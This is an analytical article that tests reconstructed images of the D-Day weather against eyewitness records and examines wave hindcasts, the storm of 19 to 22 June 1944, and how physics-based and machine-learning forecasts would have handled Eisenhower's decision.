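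A simulated storm can look realistic but be in the wrong place. *Using Cosmic Rays to Predict the Weather* (2025) compared simulated infrared images of Cyclone Freddy with real ones. Both showed an eye and spiral bands of cloud, and the simulated eye was less than 1° from the real one. That was close enough for the experiment, but 1° of latitude is about 110 km, and the simulated storm's central pressure was roughly 40 hPa too high.

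## Do the images match what people saw on 6 June 1944?

The best available test of the D-Day images is to compare them with what people who were there wrote down or photographed. Those records are consistent with a cloudy morning and a mostly clear sky by the afternoon, which is broadly how the University of Reading described the images. But the university's one published check gives the wrong time of day for the report it relies on.

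### What the six panels show

The University of Reading used a single description for all six panels, which placed cloud over much of the Channel, but Gizmodo's caption described the Channel and the French beaches as clear. Gizmodo's own article contradicted the caption, describing cloud that stretched into the Channel. Popular Science's *Forecasters recreate the weather that made D-Day possible* (2026) agreed with the university, describing a grey day over Britain and most of the Channel, with small patches starting to clear on both sides.

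The university helped make the pictures, so its description deserves the most weight. Popular Science probably relied on the press release, so its agreement adds little. Gizmodo's caption may still be right about some of the panels. The panels cover fifteen hours of a day when the sky was clearing, so the university may have been describing the earlier ones and Gizmodo the later ones.

If the panels are in UTC and three hours apart, they show the sky at 2, 5, 8 and 11 am and at 2 and 5 pm by the troops' watches. The first landing, at 6.30 am, then falls halfway between the 5 and 8 am panels. A force 4 wind carries cloud about 30 to 45 km in an hour and a half, which is roughly half the length of the landing front. Even accurate pictures would therefore leave some doubt about the cloud over a particular beach when the first men landed.

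### What people saw, hour by hour

In its 2014 article, ECMWF showed its reconstructed clouds with photographs and with extracts from the report that Stagg wrote for Eisenhower about two weeks after the landings. Eisenhower's official report, reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, describes the conditions the aircrews met. The table lists these accounts in time order, using the time on the troops' watches, which was two hours ahead of UTC.

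| Time | Place | Sky | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 am | Cotentin peninsula, west of the beaches | Enough cloud to hinder the airborne drops | Eisenhower's report |
| 4 am | At sea, on the way to the bombardment | Cloudy | Logs of HMS Frobisher and HMS Hawkins |
| 5.45 am | Landing beaches | "Beachhead clear, with low cloud inland" | Stagg's report |
| The hour before the landings | Shore defences | Large clear areas, with patches of cloud | Eisenhower's report |
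| Early morning | Approach to Omaha Beach | Dark, apparently overcast | Photographs |
| Late morning | The Channel | Clearing | Stagg's report |
| Shortly before noon | Nan White, part of Juno Beach | Still cloudy | Photograph |
| 3 pm | Sword Beach | Mainly sunny | First weather report from the beaches |
| Afternoon | Several places ashore | Sunny | Photographs |

The night drops are only a rough guide to the cloud. In his report, Eisenhower blamed "cloud and atmospheric conditions" for the failure of American pathfinders, the crews who went ahead to mark the drop zones, to find the right places on the Cotentin, but he also cited the inexperience of some American pilots. He called the British drop east of the River Orne precise, but many of those paratroopers also landed far from their drop zones, so his account is not good evidence that the cloud was thinner in the east. If the panels are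 in UTC, the midnight one shows the sky at about the time these drops began and should have cloud over the Cotentin.

Stagg's description of a clear beachhead in the early morning is hard to reconcile with the dark photographs taken off Omaha. ECMWF noted the contrast but did not explain it or state which clock Stagg was using. He was probably using the troops' time, since he was writing for Eisenhower, who ran the operation on that clock. His 5.45 am would then be about 15 minutes before sunrise and 45 minutes before the first landing. This fits Eisenhower's report of "large areas of temporarily clear sky" in the hour before the landings. If Stagg meant UTC, British troops were already ashore by then.

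Stagg may also have meant only that the beaches were clear of *low* cloud, since he contrasted them with low cloud inland. A higher layer could have kept the morning dull without hindering aircraft below it. That layer would still have been visible from above, so a grey panel and a "clear" beachhead could both be accurate.

The photographs are weaker evidence of an overcast sky than they look. De Savage (2011), in *normandy weather* on a war-gaming forum, quoted an earlier ECMWF page on D-Day. That page described the Omaha pictures as two of many that "reveal overcast conditions", but also mentioned sunnier conditions for a convoy farther from the beaches. In 2014 ECMWF wrote only that the pictures "give a dark view" of the approach. This wording is safer because the sun had only just risen and the photographers were pointing their cameras towards the shore. Near the horizon, the sides of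 broken clouds hide the gaps between them, so a sky that is half clear overhead can look overcast in the distance.

The aircrews' experience points to broken cloud. At Utah Beach, the US Ninth Air Force bombed by sight from below the cloud. Elsewhere, patches of cloud led crews to take extra care not to hit their own troops, and some bombs fell too far inland, especially at Omaha. The difference between Utah and the other beaches may have been due as much to the crews' altitude as to the weather.

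ERA5 could hardly show any difference in cloud between Utah and Omaha, because the beaches are little more than 20 km apart, less than the width of one grid box. The eyewitness accounts are more detailed than the reconstruction at this scale, so the images can't settle a disagreement between the accounts.

The evidence is clearer for later in the day. ECMWF's photograph of Canadian troops coming ashore with bicycles at Nan White shows a cloudy sky shortly before noon. According to Stagg, the Channel was clearing in the late morning, so cloud may have lingered near the coast. By the afternoon, many photographs show sunshine, including two of British troops meeting local residents, and the earlier ECMWF page described clear skies over Omaha.

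### The Sword Beach report

The first weather report the Met Office received from Normandy came from Sword, the easternmost beach. HuffPost UK's *D-Day Weather* describes mainly sunny weather, a moderate north-westerly wind, good visibility and a temperature of 59°F (15°C). There were only small amounts of broken cumulus, a heaped, fair-weather cloud, above 4,000 feet.

ECMWF dated the report to 13 UTC, which was 3 pm by the troops' watches. Other accounts support this. HuffPost UK put the observation seven and a half hours after the first landings, which is 3 pm counting from the British landings at about 7.30 am. According to BBC London's *D-Day: A crucial decision* (2008), the report reached the forecasters at Dunstable at about 3.30 pm, eight hours after the first British troops waded ashore. The half-hour difference would be the time it took to send the report. Even if HuffPost UK was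 counting from the American landings at 6.30 am, the observation was made at 2 pm.

The University of Reading, however, dated the report to "the morning of 6 June" and said that the pictures matched it. Popular Science repeated the morning date. Gizmodo also linked the report to that morning and added "ominous clouds in the distance", which the university had not mentioned.

The university credited the Copernicus Climate Change Service for the report. MGM's Turkish version of the Copernicus article also describes mostly sunny weather and a north-westerly force 4 wind on the morning of the 6th, but it says these conditions were "forecast" or "estimated" (the Turkish verb can mean either) and does not mention a report from the beaches. The article refers readers to ECMWF's 2014 account, which attributes the same sunshine and wind to the 13 UTC report from Sword. The description most likely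 passed from ECMWF to Copernicus and then to the university, and somebody left out the time of the report.

Copernicus seems unlikely to have been describing the weather in ERA5, because the match with the Sword report is so close. Copernicus' *Observer* (2026) also lists temperature, precipitation, wind and pressure among the main layers in the Weather Replay app, but not cloud. Copernicus probably wasn't quoting the 1944 forecast either, since Stagg had predicted cloud over about half the sky. If Copernicus was describing ERA5, and the pictures also came from ERA5, the university would have been checking ERA5 against itself.

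If anything, correcting the time of the sunny report makes the images more credible. The university's release first described thick cloud over France and the Channel on the morning of D-Day, then cited a report of sunshine that same morning as confirmation. Dating the report to the afternoon mostly removes the contradiction, because a cloudy morning could easily have given way to a sunny afternoon.

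The Sword report can only be compared with the later panels. If the panels use the troops' time, the last one shows the exact hour of the report. If they use UTC, the report falls between the noon and 3 pm panels, neither of which the university described separately. The report would match a late panel showing broken cloud or clear sky over Sword, but not one showing thick cloud there.

The north-westerly wind helps little in checking the images, because even a sequence of them shows only how the cloud moved. But the wind fits the Met Office's description of its chart for the same hour. According to that description, an area of high pressure to the south-west had not moved as far east as the forecasters had hoped, which left the Channel windy.

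Written records support the university's remark that the weather was better than on the day before. Stagg reported several layers of cloud covering the whole sky in the early hours of the 5th, with a force 5 wind. Eisenhower called the weather on the 5th "impossible" in a cable he sent to Washington at 8 am on D-Day, which is available on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site.

### ECMWF's earlier cloud maps

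ECMWF's 2014 cloud maps are the closest published comparison for the new pictures. For early morning on the 6th, they show cloud starting to clear over the Channel and covering part of the sky over the beaches. That is more cloud than Stagg reported over the beachhead but less than the dark photographs suggest, so the evidence neither contradicts the maps nor strongly confirms them. The later maps show the Channel continuing to clear, as Stagg reported for the late morning.

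The university describes the 2026 pictures similarly, as showing a sky that was clearing but not yet clear. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both reconstructions probably used ECMWF models and many of the same readings, so they could share the same mistakes. Welker and colleagues, who used an American reanalysis, also found signs of possible low cloud over the beaches.

The 2014 maps did less well on other days. On 5 June they showed the sky clearing a little later than Stagg's account implies, and later that day they showed less cloud than he reported. Even an hour's delay would put the edge of the cloud about 55 km out of place at the speed of the cold front that crossed Ireland on the 4th.

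ECMWF also mapped the cloud for 18 to 23 June, when a gale struck the Normandy coast. On these maps, cloud over the Channel came and went, in "only limited agreement" with Stagg's summaries. ECMWF used the same method and much the same kinds of readings for both periods, so the better match on 6 June may partly reflect weather that was easier to reconstruct, or luck.

Some of the disagreement could come from Stagg's reporting. His report for 8 June gave stronger winds than ECMWF's reconstruction, but the crews of two cruisers off Normandy recorded light airs and force 3 that evening, which supports the reconstruction. ECMWF thought conditions varied too much across the Channel to fit his report's short format. Stagg could have simplified the cloud in the same way, so "Beachhead clear" may not describe all five beaches.

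### How accurate is the cloud in a reanalysis?

ECMWF warned that cloud was especially hard to reconstruct from 1944 observations, but it did not quantify the accuracy of its cloud maps.

Scientists can compare ERA5's cloud with satellite records only for recent decades, and a good match there would overstate its accuracy for D-Day. Modern satellite readings of temperature and humidity improve ERA5's cloud even when they don't measure cloud directly. For 1944, the model had to estimate moisture mostly from surface readings.

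The closest test is Lopez and Matricardi's comparison of simulated and real visible images, which found correlations mostly above 0.6 outside the tropics. ERA5's picture of 1944 should be less accurate than that at individual points, but it could still be right about a cloud bank several hundred kilometres wide.

### How much does the agreement prove?

The photographs, pilots' accounts and observers' notes on cloud are a fair test of the images, because ECMWF's 2014 reconstruction apparently did not use them and ERA5 probably did not either. This includes the word "cloudy" in HMS Frobisher's log, although the reanalysis may have used the pressure recorded on the same page.

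The wind in the Sword report is a less independent check on the reconstruction. Ships off the Normandy shore reported wind and pressure throughout the day, and those readings had already brought the reconstruction closer to the real wind. The Sword report itself probably wasn't used, because ECMWF's observations from Normandy were all nominally from ships. But a reanalysis that used readings from nearby ships should get the wind at Sword roughly right, so a match in wind is little evidence that its cloud is right.

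The written accounts are also not fully independent. Eisenhower's report put the cloud base "generally above 4,000 feet", the same height as in the Sword report, which may be the source of the figure. HuffPost UK's account of large clear areas before the landings closely follows Eisenhower's wording. Counting each account separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Scale is another difficulty. Under a cloud base of 4,000 feet (1.2 km), an observer looking 10° above the horizon sees the bottom of a cloud at a distance of

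$$\frac{1.2}{\tan 10^\circ} \approx 7 \text{ km}$$

The part of the cloud layer above that angle covers about 150 square kilometres, roughly a sixth of an ERA5 grid box. The observer at Sword could have been under a large gap while most of the box was cloudy, so an observation from one beach can't prove the picture wrong or do much to confirm it.

"Mainly sunny" is also an easy description to match. Suppose a good reconstruction would agree with such a report four times out of five, and one with no skill at all would agree by chance two times out of five. (These numbers are invented.) One match then multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is good by

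$$\frac{0.8}{0.4} = 2$$

One match would raise even odds to two to one, which is helpful but far from proof. Five independent matches would raise them to 32 to one. The entries for D-Day can't be combined that way, because several describe the same stretch of sky within an hour or two, and some conflict.

Researchers could test the images better using the Met Office's Daily Weather Reports for 1944, which are online and include observers' notes from British stations at fixed hours. They could compare the cloud recorded at dozens of those stations with the panel nearest in time, and count how often the two agreed. Repeating the count for other days in June would show whether the level of agreement on D-Day was typical. Neither the university nor ECMWF seems to have published such a test.

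Comparing the images with what people saw would mainly measure the images' accuracy over Britain, where the university described most of the cloud. It would be less informative about Normandy at dawn, because the Met Office had no weather report from the beaches until the afternoon.

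## How narrow was the margin in the weather?

All six pictures are of 6 June, so they can't show whether the weather could have stopped the invasion "a day earlier, or a few hours either way", as Hawkins claims. Testing that claim requires comparing the wind and waves, as well as the cloud, on D-Day and the days around it. ECMWF's 2014 article covered all three.

To estimate the waves, ECMWF fed winds from its 16 km forecasts into a separate model of the sea surface with a grid of about 11 km. The model calculates significant wave height, the average height of the highest third of the waves. The table shows the largest single waves, which are about twice as high. Stagg's figures come from his report to Eisenhower of 22 June.

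| Date | Wind | Cloud | Largest waves (ECMWF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Stagg: force 5 from the west-south-west in the early hours, force 4 in the evening. ECMWF: quite strong over much of the Channel early on | Stagg: whole sky covered, in several layers, in the early hours. ECMWF: overcast early, then less cloud than Stagg reported | 3–4 m in the Channel overnight, then 2–3 m, with a rise above 3 m in the afternoon |
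| 6 June | Sword Beach report: north-westerly force 4. ECMWF: strengthening in the early morning | Broken, and clearing during the day | Above 2 m in mid-Channel; rising above 1 m off the beaches in the morning |
| 7 June | ECMWF: weaker, northerly. Stagg: windier | Not stated | Below 2 m in mid-Channel from the early hours; below 1 m between the Isle of Wight and Normandy by late evening |
| 8 June | ECMWF: light off Normandy, stronger south-westerly on the English side from the afternoon. Stagg: windier, especially late in the day | ECMWF: building on the English side from the afternoon | Not simulated |

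Weather reports from the south coast of England and the logs of two cruisers off Normandy support ECMWF's lighter winds for the 7th. Stagg's report probably overstated the wind for both days after the landings.

### A day earlier

The evidence for the 5th supports Hawkins. Stagg's estimate of force 5 is the lowest for the wind that morning. Observers measured force 6 to 7 in the Channel at some point that day, and Welker and colleagues described gale-force winds at dawn. The estimates probably refer to different places and hours, but all exceed the planners' limits for the landings. Fleming adds that the wind along the French coast was strong and onshore, which would have made landings impossible.

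A wave's energy rises with the square of its height. The largest waves in mid-Channel fell from 3–4 m on the night of 4–5 June to a little over 2 m on the 6th, so they carried roughly a quarter to a half as much energy.

One convoy met similar seas on 4 June. According to the Navy Department Library's *Chapter 6*, part of a US naval history of the invasion, 138 tank landing craft and a few escorts bound for Utah Beach apparently missed the signal postponing the landings. At 9 am they were 25 miles south of the Isle of Wight and still heading for France. The navy sent two destroyers and an aircraft to turn them round. The craft then struggled west into a force 5 to 6 wind and short, steep waves, and none anchored in Weymouth Bay until after midnight. Crews who had trouble reaching an English anchorage in that wind would have had little chance of landing tanks on time on a defended beach.

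General Montgomery told Eisenhower on 4 June that his forces were ready to go the next day. He wrote in his memoirs that the postponement had saved the Allies from disaster.

### A few hours either way

This part of Hawkins's claim is harder to defend. He presumably meant that the weather could have arrived a little sooner or later. He can hardly have meant the hour of the landings, because the tide left the commanders little choice about that. On 6 June the first troops were due ashore between 6.30 am at Utah and Omaha and 7.45 am at one end of Juno, only 20 to 40 minutes later than the times set for the 5th.

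If the weather had arrived six hours late, the troops landing at 6.30 am would have had the conditions that actually occurred at 12.30 am. The sea in mid-Channel would have been somewhat rougher, but probably still calmer than on the previous afternoon, when the largest waves exceeded 3 m. Those waves would have coincided with the landings only if the weather had been about twelve hours late or more.

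The aircrews had less time to spare. Cloud hindered the airborne drops at about 2 am, but large areas over the shore defences were clear in the hour before the landings. If the sky had cleared four hours later, the bombers might have met the same kind of cloud that had hindered the drops. Their bombing would have been less accurate, but that alone would probably not have stopped the invasion. The troops at Omaha went ashore even though bombs meant for the defences had fallen too far inland.

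If the weather had come six hours early, the troops would have landed under a clearer sky but in a slightly rougher sea. During the morning of the 6th the wind strengthened and turned north-westerly, so the Cotentin peninsula, to the west, gave the beaches less shelter. By ECMWF's estimate, the largest waves there rose above 1 m, still far below the heights in mid-Channel on the 5th. The wind off Normandy was still light on the evening of the 8th, so the next spell of bad weather did not follow closely.

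"A few hours either way" describes what Eisenhower knew when he made the decision better than it describes the actual weather. The forecasters promised him a break of about 12 hours, according to the US naval history, or possibly 36, according to *Final Preparations for the Invasion*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. They also expected the 7th and 8th to be worse than the 6th. If the break had lasted only 12 hours, an error of a few hours in its timing could have been serious. The actual break was longer, at least off the French coast.

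### A day later

In ECMWF's simulation, the Channel was calmer on 7 June than on D-Day. The wind was weaker, and because it blew from the north, its fetch (the distance over which wind builds up waves) was only the width of the Channel.

Admiral Ramsay, the naval commander, gave a very different account in his official report, which the Navy Department Library quotes. He wrote that a delay to the 7th would have been "disastrous owing to the conditions of sea off the beaches". His judgement carries weight because his ships were there, but he was also defending the decision to sail on the 6th.

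Ramsay and ECMWF may both be partly right, because the crossing would probably have been easier on the 7th but the landing may not have been. The largest waves in ECMWF's model did not fall below 1 m along the invasion route until late on the evening of the 7th, long after a dawn landing. A northerly wind also blows more or less straight onto the Normandy beaches, and the Cotentin gives no shelter from it. The model was too coarse to show how the waves broke on the shore.

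The tide would have allowed a landing on the 7th, though Ramsay had said in May that he would accept that date only "in case of extreme necessity". By the evening of 4 June, the 7th was becoming very difficult to use. Ramsay told the meeting that Admiral Alan Kirk, who commanded the American naval task force, needed his orders within half an hour if he was to land on the 6th. If Kirk's ships sailed and Eisenhower then recalled them, the next attempt would have to be 48 hours after the first, on the 8th. That was outside the three suitable dates, so a recall would probably have meant waiting until 19 June.

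The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives a simpler reason for ruling out the 7th: the ships did not have enough fuel for a second postponement.

A wait of two weeks would have been dangerous even in perfect weather. The troops had already learned where they were going, and General Frederick Morgan, who led the early planning, had warned that giving the Germans even 48 hours' notice would seriously reduce the chances of a successful landing. According to Scientific American, a delay until the next suitable tides would also have exposed the Allies' decoy armies. Eisenhower worried about his men's morale, and about giving Germany time to start using its flying bombs, which began to hit England on 13 June.

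There was little room for another delay, but more because of tides, fuel and secrecy than because of the weather on the 7th. Bad weather even helped the Allies achieve surprise by landing on the 6th, and Ramsay thought that surprise amply justified the damage that rough seas did to their craft.

### Did cloud matter more than wind and sea?

Hawkins said that much was "riding on a small break in the cloud", which fairly describes the commanders' discussions. On 2 June the forecast for the 5th was already worsening, and the main concern was low cloud, which would affect the aircraft carrying the airborne divisions. The next evening Stagg predicted a force 5 wind in places. Ramsay still thought the navy could do its job if it had reasonable protection from the air.

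By the morning of 4 June the naval commanders had also come to oppose landing on the 5th. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, attributes the postponement to both too much wind for the landing craft and too much cloud for the bombardment. The US Army's history emphasizes air power more. Eisenhower recalled that the commanders had accepted the plan as feasible only if they could use their air superiority, and the predicted weather would have kept the air forces from doing their part.

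Cloud was also the main worry when Eisenhower decided to go on the 6th. The forecasters expected the sky to clear enough for heavy bombers overnight and at the time of the landings, but they were less sure about conditions for the fighter-bombers and the aircraft that would direct the naval guns. Leigh-Mallory called the operation "chancey", and Tedder agreed. Eisenhower had to accept that his troops might land without full air support.

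On D-Day, the wind and sea were further from what the planners had wanted. The force 4 to 5 wind raised very choppy seas that, according to the American Meteorological Society, made many of the troops sick before they landed. Mass (2021) blames the waves for lost equipment and deaths as well as seasickness, and judges the conditions "marginal, but just good enough". On 4 June the forecasters had warned the commanders to expect waves of six feet in the open sea, falling slowly, which is close to ECMWF's figure of just over 2 m for the largest waves in mid-Channel.

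The break in the cloud made it easier for Eisenhower to approve the invasion, and it helped the aircrews. But the landing craft also needed the waves to drop after 5 June, and images of cloud can't show whether they did. If the sky had cleared while the waves stayed at 3 to 4 m, Eisenhower would probably have had no way of getting his army ashore, despite the good flying weather.

### The storm of 19 to 22 June

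If Eisenhower had not invaded in early June, the next date with suitable tides would have been the 19th. The moon would not have been full, but on the evening of the 17th a ridge of high pressure covered almost all of the British Isles. Stagg later wrote that this had seemed "the ideal weather set-up" for launching an invasion. All three forecasting centres predicted calm weather.

According to D-Day Forecast's *40-Year Gale*, a web page on the storm, the commanders would have needed their final forecast by early on the 18th. During that day two things happened that the forecasters had not expected:

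- A cold front moved rapidly south-east from Iceland towards the British Isles, with high pressure building behind it.
- A low that had formed over the Mediterranean spread north over France and deepened.

The Channel now lay between high pressure to the north-west and low pressure to the south-east. Air circles clockwise around a high and anticlockwise around a low, so both systems drove air over the Channel from the north-east. The closely spaced isobars between them meant a strong wind.

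The wind on the Normandy shore blew at force 6 or more from 19 to 22 June. In ECMWF's reconstruction, it peaked at almost 15 metres per second (34 mph), or force 7, on the evening of the 20th. It had come a long way over water, from the North Sea through the Strait of Dover and down the Channel, so the waves had far more room to grow than under the northerly wind of 7 June.

Significant wave height off Normandy stayed above 1.5 m from the evening of the 19th to the evening of the 22nd, and briefly passed 2.5 m on the 20th. The largest waves that evening reached about 5 m at the eastern end of the beaches and 4 m near Omaha. On the morning of D-Day, the largest waves off the beaches had been only a little over 1 m. Wave energy increases with the square of height, so a 4 m wave has about sixteen times the energy of a 1 m wave.

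The storm also provides a check on the wave model. The crew of USS Augusta, off Omaha, reported waves of up to 12 feet (3.7 m), close to the simulated 4 m, though a US naval report gave 8 to 10 feet (2.4 to 3 m). One storm can't show that the model was equally accurate for D-Day, but the agreement makes its figures for early June more believable.

Accounts differ on when the storm would have hit an invasion on the 19th. D-Day Forecast dates the violent weather from midnight, when the fleet would have been crossing. The US naval history puts the start of the storm on the afternoon of what would have been D-Day. A later start might have been worse for the army, because the first troops could have landed and then spent three days with few reinforcements or supplies.

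Stagg added a note to his report telling Eisenhower that a delay until the next suitable tides would have brought the troops into the worst Channel weather for 20 years. (D-Day Forecast gives the figure as 40 years.) According to the Met Office, Eisenhower wrote back, "thank the Gods of war we went when we did".

The storm makes Eisenhower's decision look better in hindsight than it could have at the time. He had to weigh a marginal forecast for the 6th against an unknown one for the 19th. If he had waited, he would have had good reason to sail, because the forecast was calm and no team disagreed with it.

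### Why did one Mulberry harbour survive?

By 19 June the Allies had almost finished two artificial harbours, codenamed Mulberries, which they had towed across the Channel in pieces. Crews sank old ships and large concrete boxes to make breakwaters, and laid floating roadways from the piers to the shore. Mulberry A, for the Americans, was at Omaha Beach, and Mulberry B, for the British, was at Arromanches, on Gold Beach.

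The storm damaged Mulberry A beyond repair. Landing craft without enough engine power to ride out the waves crashed into the docks. Mulberry B was damaged too, but it survived and later handled a large share of the troops, vehicles and supplies landed in northern France.

The offshore waves don't explain the difference between the two harbours. In ECMWF's simulation, the waves were highest at the eastern end of the beaches, and Mulberry B was east of Mulberry A. But waves change as they reach shallow water, and ECMWF's 11 km grid was too coarse to simulate them at the harbours.

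In a later article, ECMWF described a study in the *Journal of Ocean Engineering and Marine Energy* that filled this gap. The researchers put ECMWF's reconstruction into SWAN, a model that Delft University of Technology developed for waves near the coast. They found that the waves were considerably lower as they approached the breakwaters of Mulberry B. Jean-Raymond Bidlot of ECMWF, one of the researchers, said this was because the waves came towards the two harbours at different angles and because underwater banks just north-east of Mulberry B absorbed and deflected some of their energy.

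This convincingly explains why Mulberry A was hit harder, but it doesn't show that the two harbours were equally strong. Differences in how the crews had built and anchored them may also have mattered.

### How unusual was June 1944?

Stagg's teams had to forecast in an unusually stormy month. Welker and colleagues compared June 1944 with every June from 1871 to 2008 in the Twentieth Century Reanalysis. They counted a low wherever a closed isobar surrounded a point of minimum pressure, and calculated the fraction of each month that lows spent over each area. They did this separately for each of the 56 ensemble members, because averaging the members first could have blurred lows that were in slightly different places.

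Over Britain and the surrounding seas, June 1944 had the seventh-highest frequency of lows and the ninth-highest maximum wind speed of the 138 Junes. Between northern Britain and southern Scandinavia, lows were present for more than half the month, compared with the normal 15–25%.

The Channel was not exceptional on either measure. Most of the lows passed to the north, and their fronts and winds reached Normandy from there. A small change in a low's track could therefore greatly change the weather on the beaches, which helps explain why the forecasters found the month so difficult.

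The exact ranks are uncertain because researchers disagree about how well this reanalysis represents storms before 1950. If it makes nineteenth-century storms too weak, 1944 will rank too high. But a separate classification of daily weather maps, by the British climatologist Hubert Lamb, also suggests that June 1944 was unusually unsettled. High pressure dominated the British Isles on 10% of days that month, about half the usual share, while low-pressure and westerly weather were much more common than normal.

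Counting lows over Britain also gives little weight to the month's worst storm in the Channel, which destroyed Mulberry A. Its winds came from a low over France, while pressure over Britain was rising.

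## Would modern forecasts, including AI ones, have made the same call?

In a postscript to his book, written about twenty-five years after D-Day, Stagg said he did not think the advances in forecasting since 1944 would have changed his advice to Eisenhower. Reports from the North Atlantic were still too sparse for reliable forecasts beyond 24 hours, and he considered the atmosphere inherently unpredictable more than a day or two ahead.

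Scientists have since tested this with hindcasts, which are forecasts run today for a past date to compare with what happened. ECMWF used a physics-based model in 2014, and a team led by Andrew Charlton-Perez of the University of Reading used AI in 2026. Each set of forecasts would probably have supported Eisenhower's decisions, first to postpone and then to go. But the AI forecasts made 6 June look much calmer than it was.

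### ECMWF's hindcasts of 2014

ECMWF ran forecasts from its reconstructed analyses, starting at midnight UTC on successive days, and compared the results with the pressure charts in Stagg's book. The table lists the forecasts by starting date, with the length of each in brackets.

| Start (midnight UTC) | Forecast for midday on 5 June | Forecast for midday on 6 June |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Low north of Scotland much too weak, Channel too calm (84 hours) | Not shown |
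| 3 June | Storm correct, but moving east a little slowly (60 hours) | Low in the North Sea too deep (84 hours) |
| 4 June | Storm correct (36 hours) | Channel roughly as it turned out (60 hours) |
| 5 June | Not applicable | Channel roughly as it turned out (36 hours) |

The forecast from 2 June would have misled the commanders, because it gave them no strong reason to call off the landings on the 5th. The forecast from 3 June predicted the storm, and ECMWF judged that this forecast would have supported a postponement. But it would also have cast doubt on landing on the 6th. The model first got both days right in the forecast from 4 June.

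Three and a half days was therefore too far ahead for a single forecast, even with a modern model, and the commanders had originally wanted five-day forecasts. A modern forecaster would also run an ensemble, which might have shown on 2 June that the outlook for the 5th was uncertain. ECMWF's comparison used one forecast for each starting time, so it gives no probabilities.

### The advantage of later readings

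The hindcasts drew on readings taken after their start times, which no forecaster could have had in 1944. ECMWF used a 24-hour assimilation cycle, so its midnight analyses included readings from the following nine hours, and its noon analyses included readings from the following 21. The nine-hour figure applies to all the forecasts in the table because they began at midnight, though ECMWF started some others at noon.

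Routine forecasts have the same advantage to a lesser degree. ECMWF's forecasts now use observations from up to three hours after their nominal starting time and reach users about eight hours after it, according to a presentation by Magnusson, an ECMWF scientist.

The nine-hour wait for readings affects which hindcasts are a fair test. Nobody could have run the forecast from midnight on 3 June until the last readings came in at 09 UTC, which was 11 am by the troops' watches. That would still have left more than ten hours before Stagg's briefing that evening, when Eisenhower provisionally postponed the landings. The forecast from midnight on 4 June would also have been ready for that evening's briefing, when he provisionally decided to go.

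The 36-hour forecasts would have come too late, because each used readings taken up to 11 am, several hours after Eisenhower had confirmed his decision at 4.15 am. He could have used only the 60-hour forecasts, and both supported the choice he made. Their last readings came 51 hours before the weather they predicted, about twice the limit Stagg had in mind.

A modern model might also have settled the argument sooner. Welker and colleagues thought the weather charts for the morning of 3 June were too uncertain to justify a postponement, while those for 18 UTC clearly supported one. ECMWF's model found the storm using only readings up to 09 UTC.

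In other ways the hindcasts were at a disadvantage. Stagg's teams had upper-air reports from around Europe that nobody had digitised by 2014. ECMWF's 84-hour forecasts must also have used the coarse 125 km grid, because its finer-grid forecasts stopped at 72 hours. It is hard to say whether these disadvantages outweighed the nine hours of extra readings.

### Would the model have caught the storm of 19 June?

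ECMWF also ran forecasts for 19 to 22 June, starting between one and four days ahead. Their details became less accurate at longer range, and they tended to make the pressure differences across the Channel too small, which would make the wind too weak. But even the four-day forecasts contained the essential development.

This is a clear improvement on 1944, when all three teams predicted calm weather on the 17th. A four-day forecast for the 19th would have started on the 15th, well before the fleet had to sail. If Eisenhower had postponed the invasion to the 19th, a modern forecast would probably have kept him from sending the fleet into the gale.

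A modern medium-range forecast wouldn't have helped Eisenhower choose, on 4 or 5 June, between the 6th and a date two weeks away. ECMWF's medium-range forecasts now run to 15 days, but that far ahead they can't reliably predict the wind in the Channel on a particular morning.

The model predicted this storm four days ahead but missed the earlier one three and a half days ahead, so how far ahead a forecast is useful evidently depends on the weather. In early June, a string of small lows was crossing a poorly observed ocean. The gale came from a larger rearrangement of highs and lows, which may have been easier to predict.

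### How an AI model learns to forecast

A physics-based model works from equations, whereas a machine-learning model, the kind of AI used for forecasting, learns from examples of past weather. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, describe the usual design. Training repeats four steps many times:

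1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, usually from ERA5.
2. It compresses this into a smaller set of numbers, and from them produces a prediction for six hours later.
3. The software compares the prediction with the ERA5 record for that time and measures the error.
4. It adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to make the error smaller.

To forecast further ahead, the trained model takes its own prediction as the next starting point. A two-day forecast takes eight such steps.

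Machine-learning forecasting has something in common with Krick's analogue method, since both predict the weather from past weather. But Krick relied on finding one old chart like the current one, and close matches are rare. A machine-learning model learns how pressure, wind and temperature tend to change together over a few hours, and it can combine those patterns to forecast weather that wasn't in its training data.

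Researchers train these models on a reanalysis, and often test them against one, because it gives a value for every point on the grid, at every hour, for decades. A few hundred weather stations can't show whether a model put a low over the right part of the Atlantic.

Testing a model against the record it was trained on can make it look too good. Dacre and colleagues point out that ERA5 underestimates winds near the surface, so a model could copy that error and still score well. To address this, they also compared forecasts with ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses. They used only storms from after the training period.

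If the D-Day model was trained on the usual data, which start in 1979, June 1944 passes the second of these tests, because the model could not have memorised the storm. But it would have learned from decades with satellites, and its forecast would have started from a reconstruction of the atmosphere based on far fewer readings.

### The 50 AI forecasts of D-Day

Charlton-Perez and six co-authors published *Pressure: reimagining the D-Day forecast through machine learning* in the journal *Weather* in 2026. According to the University of Reading, they produced 50 forecasts of the storm to see how confident the AI would have been about 5 and 6 June.

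The university's announcement did not name the model or its starting data. The starting data were most likely ERA5, since a model trained on ERA5 works best with the same kind of input. The model may have been ECMWF's AI ensemble. ECMWF's medium-range ensemble has 50 members plus a control, but the matching number is weak evidence for this.

For 5 June, the model put the storm in the right place and correctly predicted poor conditions over Normandy. Charlton-Perez said the risk of dangerous winds was high enough to justify a day's delay. For 6 June, the model moved the storm towards Norway much too fast, so it predicted calmer seas, lighter winds and clearer skies than actually occurred. The forecasts still gave a 30% chance that the wind would exceed the safety limit for landing craft.

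The university described this as a real risk "hidden behind its reassuring overall picture". An average can hide such a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35 of the 50 forecasts had a wind of 8 mph and the other 15 had 18 mph. The average would be 11 mph, within the planners' force 3 limit for onshore winds, although 30% of the forecasts would be well above that limit. But forecasters run ensembles to find such cases, so a modern forecaster would be unlikely to overlook this one.

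The model's mistake closely resembles the one Stagg's teams made. They too expected the low to leave towards Norway instead of drifting south.

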